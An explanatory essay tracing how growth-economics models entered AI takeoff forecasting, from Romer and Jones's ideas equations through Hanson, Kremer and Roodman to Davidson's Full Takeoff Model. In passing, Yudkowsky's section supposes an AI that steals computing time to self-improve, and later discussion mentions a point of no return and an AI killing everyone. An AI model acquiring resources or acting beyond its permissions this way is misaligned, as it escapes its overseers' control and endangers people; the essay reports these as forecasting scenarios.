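# How growth economics entered AI safety through takeoff forecasts and not through technical alignment research

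## The growth equation behind takeoff forecasts

Growth economics studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed its equations, mainly to answer questions about speed. Their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating human cognitive work to far surpassing it, and a takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last. Growth models are now central to many takeoff forecasts. Technical alignment research, the part of AI safety that develops methods for making AI systems pursue intended goals and for checking that they do, has borrowed little from growth economics. Economists wrote the main equation used in takeoff forecasts decades ago to explain why income per person in the United States has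 risen by around 2 percent a year for 150 years.

### Ideas as an input

Most inputs to production serve one user at a time, so a million workers need a million computers. But a million people can use the same spreadsheet code simultaneously once somebody has written it, as *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) points out. Economists call such goods nonrival.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm that makes computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then produces 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without any more design work, because both factories use the same design. If the firm had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times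 the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including design, would therefore more than double output. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why more people looking for ideas can raise everyone else's income.

To turn this into a theory of growth, Romer needed an ideas production function, an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge. He chose

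dA/dt = δ · H · A

where A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt the number of new ideas per unit of time, H the amount of trained skill at work in research, and δ a constant for how productive that skill is. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH. A research force of constant size therefore produces constant growth for ever. Romer was candid about where that result came from: "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". It depends on A entering the equation with an exponent of exactly one, so that a doubling of knowledge doubles what each researcher discovers. He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and the form was convenient.

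If the growth rate equals δH, doubling the research effort H doubles the growth rate, and a steadily expanding research force makes growth accelerate without end. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record. Later data on computer chips also contradict it. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35 percent a year, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Jones reports that the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold over the same period. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate of chip density should have risen 18-fold too.

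With the symbols that the AI literature now mostly uses, Jones's equation reads

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, measures how much the rate of discovery rises when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much; at λ = 0.5 they discover only about 41 percent more, because they duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, meaning how quickly further ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. With β = 0 and λ = 1 the equation is Romer's. With β between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps researchers add to the stock, though less than in proportion. Above 1, each further unit of knowledge takes more work than the last. (Jones often writes φ for 1 − β, so readers will meet both versions.)

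The steady growth rate follows in three lines. Write g for the growth rate of A. Dividing the equation by A gives

g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Then L^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. For g to stay constant the two must cancel, so λn = βg, and

g = λn/β

Growth in A also converges to this rate. If A grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find faster than new researchers can compensate, so growth slows. If A grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. With λ = 1, β = 2 and a research force expanding by 4 percent a year, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate β from Moore's Law. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 45 years, or some 6.4 percent a year. Dividing that by the 35 percent annual growth of chip density gives a β of 0.18 if λ is 1, close to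 Jones's value of about 0.2. Jones puts β near 3 for the US economy as a whole.

Economists call this type of model semi-endogenous. Research produces the growth, but steady growth requires ever more research effort. If research effort stops increasing, the growth rate falls towards zero, and A rises only as elapsed time to the power 1/β (the square root of time when β = 2). A one-off increase in government-funded research raises the level of income and speeds up growth temporarily, but does not permanently change the growth rate.

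Some economists did not accept that conclusion. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes rival models, by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others, in which a larger population creates more product lines and researchers spread out across them. The number of researchers per product stays the same, so growth does not accelerate with population and can continue without population growth. Jones objected that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, Romer's problem returns, and if it rises faster, long-run growth depends on population growth after all. Takeoff modellers have mostly followed Jones. His equation suits their purpose because it makes growth depend on how fast the supply of researchers can expand, which was a prospect he could treat as remote.

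### From human researchers to AI labour

Human researchers multiply slowly. Digital ones can multiply as fast as chips and software allow, and a particular substitution in Jones's equation captures this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out step by step. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software instead of the knowledge of a whole economy, and let AI systems do all the research on that software. If C is the stock of chips devoted to the work, the amount of research labour is

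L = C · A

since a doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The product C · A also has a name of its own, effective compute. Putting it in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, after division by A, a growth rate of

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

In the human version, A appeared only with the exponent −β, so progress could only slow further progress. Here better software also enlarges the research force, which adds λ to the exponent. With C constant, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ exceeds β, and falls if β exceeds λ.

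Forecasters usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to software research. The steady-growth formula explains what it measures. When research effort grows at the rate n, software efficiency grows at λ/β times that rate, so each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of software efficiency. If r is above 1, one doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. The improved software then supplies more than the extra effort that the next round requires, and progress speeds up. A self-sustaining acceleration of this sort, from better software alone with no additional chips, is a software intelligence explosion. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio λ/β are different numbers, but both exceed 1 under the same condition.)

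If λ = 1 and C is constant, β determines whether growth in software efficiency (A) speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1−β), which is about 1.41 when β = 0.5 and one half when β = 2.

| β | r | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times as high | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
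| 2 | 0.5 | half as high | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Automating research can make software progress much faster even when r is below 1 and progress is not self-sustaining. If the stock of chips grows at a constant rate c, the same algebra as before gives software efficiency a steady growth rate of c · r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 software improves as fast as the chip stock grows, and at r = 0.9 it improves nine times as fast. A human research force growing at rate c would give a rate of only r · c. A forecast that reports only whether r exceeds 1 therefore omits this speedup. Estimates of r for real software vary widely, with some below 1 and some above.

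Because A measures efficiency, the equation with this substitution describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion proper. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Whether it is a lower bound in practice depends on the equation's other simplifications, such as leaving out human researchers and any separate need for chips to run experiments.

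### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The middle row of the table shows exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, as with compound interest. The quantity stays finite however long the growth continues. The top row shows hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time of 12/(1 − 0.71), or roughly 41 months, when software efficiency becomes infinite on paper. Most of the increase comes at the very end, with efficiency up 14-fold after 30 months and nearly 1,800-fold after 40.

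In general, if growth starts at the rate g₀ and λ exceeds β, the equation reaches an infinite value after a time 1/((λ − β) · g₀). Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Many writers on AI use "explosive growth" for any growth whose rate keeps rising, while others reserve the phrase for growth above a fixed threshold, often 30 percent a year for the whole economy. An economy growing at a constant 40 percent a year is explosive only in the threshold sense.

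Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the curve to actually reach infinity. Software efficiency may have an upper limit, and the curve would flatten into an S-shape as it neared that limit, much as a population that grows exponentially at first levels off when food runs short. Modellers who use hyperbolic equations claim only that the curve may fit well for a while. That can still be a strong claim, because if the limit lies several orders of magnitude above the starting point, the equation could describe an enormous change in ability even if it held only briefly.

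Ord adds a reason to doubt a singularity that would apply even without ultimate limits. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. They design a model, train it, and use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, whether a month or a minute, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the additions become. A singularity requires rounds to shrink towards zero length fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. With rounds of fixed length, growth can still outpace every exponential. An equation whose continuous form leads to a singularity may instead produce double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord concludes that growth faster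 than exponential but without a singularity, which looks unusual in the continuous equations, is the normal case once rounds have a minimum length. For forecasts of the next few years, this means that the hyperbola becomes unreliable when its doubling time approaches the time developers need to train a new model.

### Substitution and the automation of research tasks

L = C · A applies when AI does all of the research. On the way there, people and machines share the work, and the outcome depends on how well the one can stand in for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A standard formula, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use for capital and labour, turns it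 into output. With equal weights on two inputs K and L,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a laboratory with one unit of computers (K) and one of researchers (L) produces an output of 1, and then gets a hundred times the computers with the same staff. Output rises to about 30 if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, and to 10 if σ is 1, where the formula becomes the square root of K times L. If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.98, and no number of additional computers can bring it to 2. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output in this way. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than 1, which is why labour still holds back output after two centuries of accumulating machines.

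Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, carried this reasoning into the ideas production function. In their model, research consists of a great many tasks, such as gathering data, running experiments and solving equations. People perform each task until it becomes possible to automate it, and from then on one unit of machinery does the work of one unit of labour. With X_i for the labour or machinery applied to task i, new ideas arrive at the rate

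dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

The integral adds up the contributions of all tasks. A negative ρ means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so each task is a weak link. A shortage in one task limits total output, and doing more of the others cannot fully make up for it.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer limit research output. Automating half of the tasks then multiplies output by four. The arithmetic resembles that of a job done in successive steps. If half the steps take no time and the staff freed from them join the remaining steps, those steps take half as long, and the whole job takes a quarter of the time. The gain is 100-fold at 90 percent automation and 10,000-fold at 99 percent. Each of these gains is the maximum for that share of automation. Aghion and colleagues show that a single advance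 in automation of this kind raises the level of research output but does not change its long-run growth rate, because people remain the scarce input.

If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the effective research force grows exponentially even without hiring. At σ = 0.5, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks a year is equivalent to expanding the research staff by about 10 percent a year, as long as the stock of machinery grows even faster. This raises the growth rate to a higher but constant level. Gradual automation can therefore continue for a long time, and approach completeness, without causing a growth explosion.

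When machines take over the last task, the ceiling disappears. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. Fully automating the production of goods causes this if technology keeps improving. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the singularity of the hyperbolic equation. In their model, fully automating research causes this whenever β is below 1. This condition is equivalent to r > 1 when λ = 1, as they assume, although the feedback here runs through the economy, where better ideas raise output and people invest part of that output in more machines to do research.

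A singularity requires machines to take over every task only if the elasticity is below 1. At 1, Aghion and colleagues find that a singularity can occur with only half of the tasks automated in both production and research, if ideas raise output strongly enough. Above 1, accumulating capital is enough, without further automation. They treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural case, partly because an elasticity above 1 would make researchers inessential even before AI.

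*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software loop and the economic loop in one model. Research and automation in each sector raise the productivity of research in the others, so better software can speed up work on chips, and vice versa. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. Software research with r below 1 could therefore still be part of an explosion if progress in other sectors makes up the shortfall.

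## How arguments about explosive growth reached AI strategy groups

The idea that growth can feed on itself came into the AI debate partly from research on population history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from Thomas Malthus's assumption that population expands until income per person is back at subsistence level, so that better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. He added that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. If g stands for inventiveness per person and p for population,

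growth rate of technology = g · p

growth rate of population = g · p / (land's share in production)

Dividing by land's share accounts for crowding. The less production depends on a fixed supply of land, the more extra people a given improvement can feed. The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

Kremer's figures fit the prediction that population growth rates rise in proportion to population well for some periods and poorly for others. Between 1750 and 1960 world population rose from 720 million to 3 billion, a little over fourfold, and its annual growth rate rose from 0.45 to 2 percent, about 4.5-fold. But between 5000 BC and AD 1 population rose 34-fold while the growth rate less than doubled. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations grew faster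 in both technology and population.

He found that the result survives in weaker form if ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation. The population growth rate is then proportional to p raised to the power 1 − β · (land's share). With β = 1 and a land share of one third, the exponent is two thirds and growth still accelerates. With β near 3, Jones's value for the US economy, the same land share gives an exponent of zero, so growth is exponential. A land share of one tenth with that β gives an exponent of 0.7.

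Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to a larger population. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, explains why AI could restart the acceleration. Once AI systems can substitute for workers, a society can spend its output on more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output.

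### Smooth acceleration or separate growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist who became one of the main participants in debates about AI takeoff, read the long-run record differently, as a sequence of exponential growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output, with some substitutions for the earliest dates. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinite output in 2004. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, though it also had more parameters to adjust.

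Hanson preferred a version with three modes of growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was over a hundred times faster than the last, and another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. He also estimated when the jump might come by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. This gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he chose.

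Hanson's forecast rests on a small sample of two or three past transitions and depends heavily on how the growth modes combine. With the sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also inferred the 6.3-year doubling time for the full industrial rate. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained as the middle of a slow transition to that rate. Growth has not sped up towards it since.

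Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wanted to know whether long-run history gives any reason to expect explosive growth, and David Roodman addressed the question in a 2020 report for the foundation. He modelled the growth rate as s · Y^B, where Y is world output and s a constant, and added random shocks so that the model could give a range of possible futures. Growth is exponential if B = 0 and accelerates if B is above zero. At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model. Fitted to estimates of output since 10,000 BC, the model gave 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite. Roodman treated this result as evidence that the steady growth of the past century may not be a stable state, rather than as a literal prediction.

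Ben Garfinkel, then at the University of Oxford, argued the same year that the data do not support a hyperbolic trend. In his view, estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show a gradual acceleration, and a single shift from slow to fast growth around the Industrial Revolution can explain the more recent figures. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested an exponent of exactly 1, and that rejecting this value does not rule out lower ones that also imply acceleration.

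Garfinkel's doubt about the data is hard to answer because the studies share their sources. Kremer took most of his figures from one historical atlas of population. DeLong reused them and calculated early income per person from population growth with a simple formula. Hanson then fitted his growth modes to DeLong's series. The three studies therefore don't independently confirm that growth has sped up, and the figures before about 1500 are hardly enough to distinguish a smooth curve from a few jumps.

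### From machine workers to self-improving machines

On 30 September 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, that he had finally done a formal analysis of what AI would do to growth. The full paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a textbook growth model and allows computers to fill human jobs once they are cheap enough. It needs no historical trend. Steady growth in the model is

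(technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × rate at which computer prices fall) / (1 − share of other capital − computer share)

Hanson put technology growth at 1 percent a year, population growth at 1.5 percent, and the shares of labour, computers and other capital at 25, 2 and 50 percent. The shares add up to less than 100 percent because he assumed diminishing returns to keep the estimate conservative. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. Before machine intelligence, the formula gives annual growth of 4.3 percent. Afterwards, computers take over labour's 25 percent share. The numerator rises because an input that gets cheaper by 35 percent a year replaces one that grows by 1.5 percent, and the denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Growth rises to 45 percent a year, which doubles world output every 18 months.

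In Hanson's model, the doubling time becomes 27 months if customers insist on human workers for jobs worth 5 percent of output. Wages fall along with computer prices in the main version, although people who own capital can still grow richer. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, reducing the human share from 25 to 24 percent is enough to replace steady growth with continually accelerating growth.

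The machines in this model are only as able as people. In late 2008, Hanson debated online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that models like Hanson's left out the main issue, which is what happens when systems smarter than any human design still smarter ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated that issue as a question about the return on investment, namely how much more cognitive work an AI gains by putting cognitive work into better algorithms or faster computers.

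He illustrated the possibilities with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all of them had emerged immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

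Applied to AI, k below 1 means each improvement leads to a smaller one, perhaps because exponentially more computing brings only linear gains in performance. Yudkowsky associated a k slightly above 1 with Hanson, since an economy full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky himself argued for a k well above 1 with short delays, because an AI that can rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, does not have to wait for new chip factories.

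The evidence Yudkowsky collected is mixed. Exponentially more computing power lets a chess program search only linearly deeper. Yet Deep Rybka 3, a later program, used about a fifth of the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and was rated some 500 points higher. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to reach *Homo erectus*. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky suspected that annual progress in many fields had stayed roughly constant.

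Yudkowsky concluded from this that no single growth law covers every kind of cognitive investment, and that it is a mistake to pick one historical curve as the precedent for AI. In particular, people achieved all past economic growth with essentially the same brains, whereas an AI could reinvest in improving its own. He wanted models of the underlying causes, stated precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He did not supply such a model himself, and none of his examples measured AI systems doing AI research. The ratio r covers a narrower version of his question because it leaves out gains in the AI workers' own ability.

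### World output as a measure of takeoff

By the late 2010s, writers on AI risk agreed that takeoff speed mattered but used "slow" to mean different things. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition that AI Impacts, a research group, later used in its search for historical precedents. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate.

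Christiano expected very powerful AI to raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year, some years before more advanced AI could double output annually. He thought output was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. If he is right, rising growth would make it obvious that transformative AI was coming, and governments and researchers would have a few years to respond.

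Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in 2020 to using gross domestic product (GDP) in this way. He also rejected a definition of transformative AI by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. He thought planning should focus on the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome from AI. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, though he thought before was more likely. Yudkowsky held a more extreme version, in which world growth might stay near 5 percent until an AI kills everyone, so that the economy would never double within a year.

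GDP can also mislead when AI progress is steady. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. World output then grows by 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and rises more than fivefold in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the end of the second year, when output is only about a fifth above its starting level. No four-year doubling comes first, so Christiano's definition classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

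Much of the dispute therefore depends on what weaker AI systems do before the decisive ones arrive. Their effects will appear in GDP if companies can use them profitably across the economy, but will barely appear until late if the systems mostly speed up research inside AI laboratories or if adoption lags far behind ability.

### The reviews of growth models

Roodman's report extrapolated from history. Two further reviews examined what existing growth models imply if AI can do human work. One of them, Trammell and Korinek's survey, first appeared in 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where Philip Trammell worked. They wrote it for economists curious about the idea of a technological singularity and for believers in it who wanted to learn the economics. They also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that many people who fund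 or do research on AI risk read.

Trammell and Korinek's survey translates many published models into a common notation to compare the conditions under which AI would end the steady growth of the industrial era. The outcomes range from a fall in the growth rate to infinite output in finite time, and they give no probabilities. Their main condition is that capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour in producing goods, including machines, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Growth then accelerates dramatically, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. In the simplest case, machines build more machines without human help, and output grows exponentially even if technology stands still. The effects of automating research alone are less certain.

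In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek consider whether natural resources would prevent explosive growth. In their calculation, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income going to inputs that cannot accumulate. Today those inputs include labour and receive about two thirds of income, so technology growth of 1 percent a year yields output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced labour, only land and other fixed resources would remain in that group. Assuming these received 5 percent of income, which is above their present share, the same technology growth would yield output growth of 20 percent. Output would not accelerate without limit, but it would grow more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. With a lower elasticity, land would eventually halt growth.

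They also argue that full automation does not depend on rapid progress in AI. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy did put a number on the prospect. The question was whether advanced AI could raise world growth above 30 percent a year, and Davidson approached it by examining a range of growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarise his reasoning: if AI lets capital replace labour, the increasing returns that made growth accelerate until about 1900 come back. By their account he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. (A later report that Open Philanthropy published in 2023 has a different subject, the speed of takeoff itself.)

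### Three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI and had support from Open Philanthropy. Davidson and Anton Korinek commented on their paper, so its conclusions are not fully independent of the earlier reports. They use the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth and require output to exceed its previous peak by that much, so that recovery from a disaster does not count.

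Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument rests on increasing returns. The parameter d measures how output responds to physical inputs, with d = 1 if doubling all machines and AI workers doubles output with technology held fixed. Growth accelerates if r + d exceeds 1, where r is now the return to research in the whole economy. They take r = 0.32 from a well-known study of US productivity, so d need only exceed 0.68. If d = 1, doubling all inputs, including research, would eventually multiply output by 2.5. A software intelligence explosion requires r to exceed 1, but r can be far lower here because society also reinvests its output in chips and machines.

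The second argument assumes no technological progress. Growth can still pass 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a cost of $15,000 per AI worker from 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. To grow 30 percent a year, an economy would then have to invest about 20 percent of its output, a common rate in Western countries. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to invest all of its output. At the rate they cite, falling hardware prices would offset that tenfold increase in about eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that huge demand for chips would not raise their price.

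Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even a one-time gain could be enough for explosive growth if it came quickly. The 100-fold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 applies to the whole economy as well as to research. Spread over less than about 17 years, it would mean average growth above 30 percent a year. They consider this their weakest argument. The 100-fold figure assumes unlimited machinery, and they estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

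They set these arguments against nine objections and judged how likely each one is to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply by Erdil and Besiroglu | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Economic and military incentives work against lasting worldwide limits | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold, and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
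| Automation takes many decades | More than 40 years is implausible, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to align for wide use | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Past errors in GDP show no consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could be enough without new ideas | Very unlikely |
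| People prefer human services | Even if 5 to 10 percent of tasks stay human, output could rise 1,000-fold or more | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far from them | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. The comparison is imperfect, as they partly concede, because the large data centres that train AI systems are easier to monitor than a smuggled blueprint.

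They treat alignment as a limit on automation. If companies cannot trust AI systems with certain decisions, people have to keep making them, and those tasks limit the gains from automating the rest. If people keep doing a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third, the one-time gain shrinks to eightfold, which they accept could plausibly prevent explosive growth. They regard both numbers as pessimistic. In the model, people do not use unreliable AI, so it does not cover the harm from unsafe systems that companies deploy anyway.

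Erdil and Besiroglu rate every objection as unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, but they put explosive growth this century at only about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all economic tasks. Small chances add up, so if five independent objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the objections are not independent, since many require a low elasticity of substitution, so the combined chance is smaller than such a calculation implies. They call any probability of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonably low, but also warn against high confidence, because the models have to extend far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

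William Nordhaus, an economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in existing statistics. If computers were about to drive growth by themselves, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should be a rising share of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded in a 2021 paper that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI systems. Tests that rely on total output or productivity would also give little warning of a late and sudden rise. In the example of an AI sector growing tenfold a year, world growth was an unremarkable 4 percent in the first year and 80 percent two years later. The share of computers and software in capital should respond sooner, because it does not depend on AI already being a large part of the economy.

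## Models that forecast the speed of AI takeoff

In his 2021 report, Davidson examined whether AI could cause explosive growth. In 2023, for his next Open Philanthropy project, he modeled how long the transition would take. His Full Takeoff Model extends a forecasting method that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI with the algorithms of the time. She assumed that better algorithms would lower this requirement at a steady exponential rate, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make training runs larger. Her median forecast for when training runs would be large enough to meet the requirement was 2050.

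In Cotra's method, AI has no effect on progress in chips or algorithms. Davidson changed this by using semi-endogenous growth equations for both and letting AI systems that can do part of the research speed up the rest. He explains the change in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his findings.

### The steps of the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* defines "readily" to mean that switching to AI would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it made this a priority. This is a measure of what AI can do,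 and actual use could lag well behind. Davidson expected the rise in ability to take about three years, but expected companies to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of tasks to over 95 percent, provided that the AI systems are aligned.

The model's most important input is the computation required to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) with 2020 algorithms, tens of billions of times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. This is in line with Cotra's estimates, which are based on comparisons with the human brain. Another input, the effective compute gap, is the ratio of the training computation required for all cognitive tasks to that required for the easiest 20 percent. Davidson set it at 10,000, so in the model AI can do the easiest 20 percent once a training run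 reaches the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP.

Some of his evidence suggested a small gap, and some a large one. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If even a well-trained chimpanzee could not do 20 percent of human tasks, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to close the gap. This would take only about ten times the computation, since developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size. But the comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may master some tasks long before others because it can memorise more or because training data for those tasks are plentiful. People may have automated over 80 percent of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that do not help automate the rest. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation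 than others.

How fast AI crosses the gap depends on three quantities. Let D be the money spent on the largest training run, H the number of computations that a dollar buys, and S the efficiency of the software. Then

effective compute of the largest run = D · H · S

If this product grows by a factor m every year, takeoff lasts

T = log(10,000) / log(m)

years. At m = 5 that is 5.7 years, and at m = 100 it is two. Davidson thought that m would probably exceed 5 and could reach 100. A takeoff of three years requires a little over 21-fold growth a year.

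Hardware and software efficiency each follow an ideas production function of Jones's type. In simplified form,

dH/dt = δ · R_H^λ · H^(1−β)

dS/dt = δ · R_S^λ · S^(1−β)

with separate values of δ, λ and β for chips and for software. R_H and R_S stand for the research effort on each. They come from further production functions, which combine equipment, human researchers and AI labour much as Aghion and colleagues do in their model of research tasks. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, a third function of the same kind covers goods and services. At every time step, the model uses the output of all three to calculate the capital, effective compute and automation available in the next.

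In these equations, automation speeds up the research that leads to further automation. A larger training run produces an AI that can do more tasks. If there are enough chips to run enough copies, the AI takes over those tasks in research, and people move to the tasks that remain. R_H and R_S rise, H and S grow faster, and the next level of automation arrives sooner. Davidson estimated that automating 20 percent of research tasks would make AI research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times. These estimates are modest, since spreading the same researchers over the remaining tasks would alone give speedups of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. Even so, the feedback shortened takeoff in his simulations by a factor of about 2.5.

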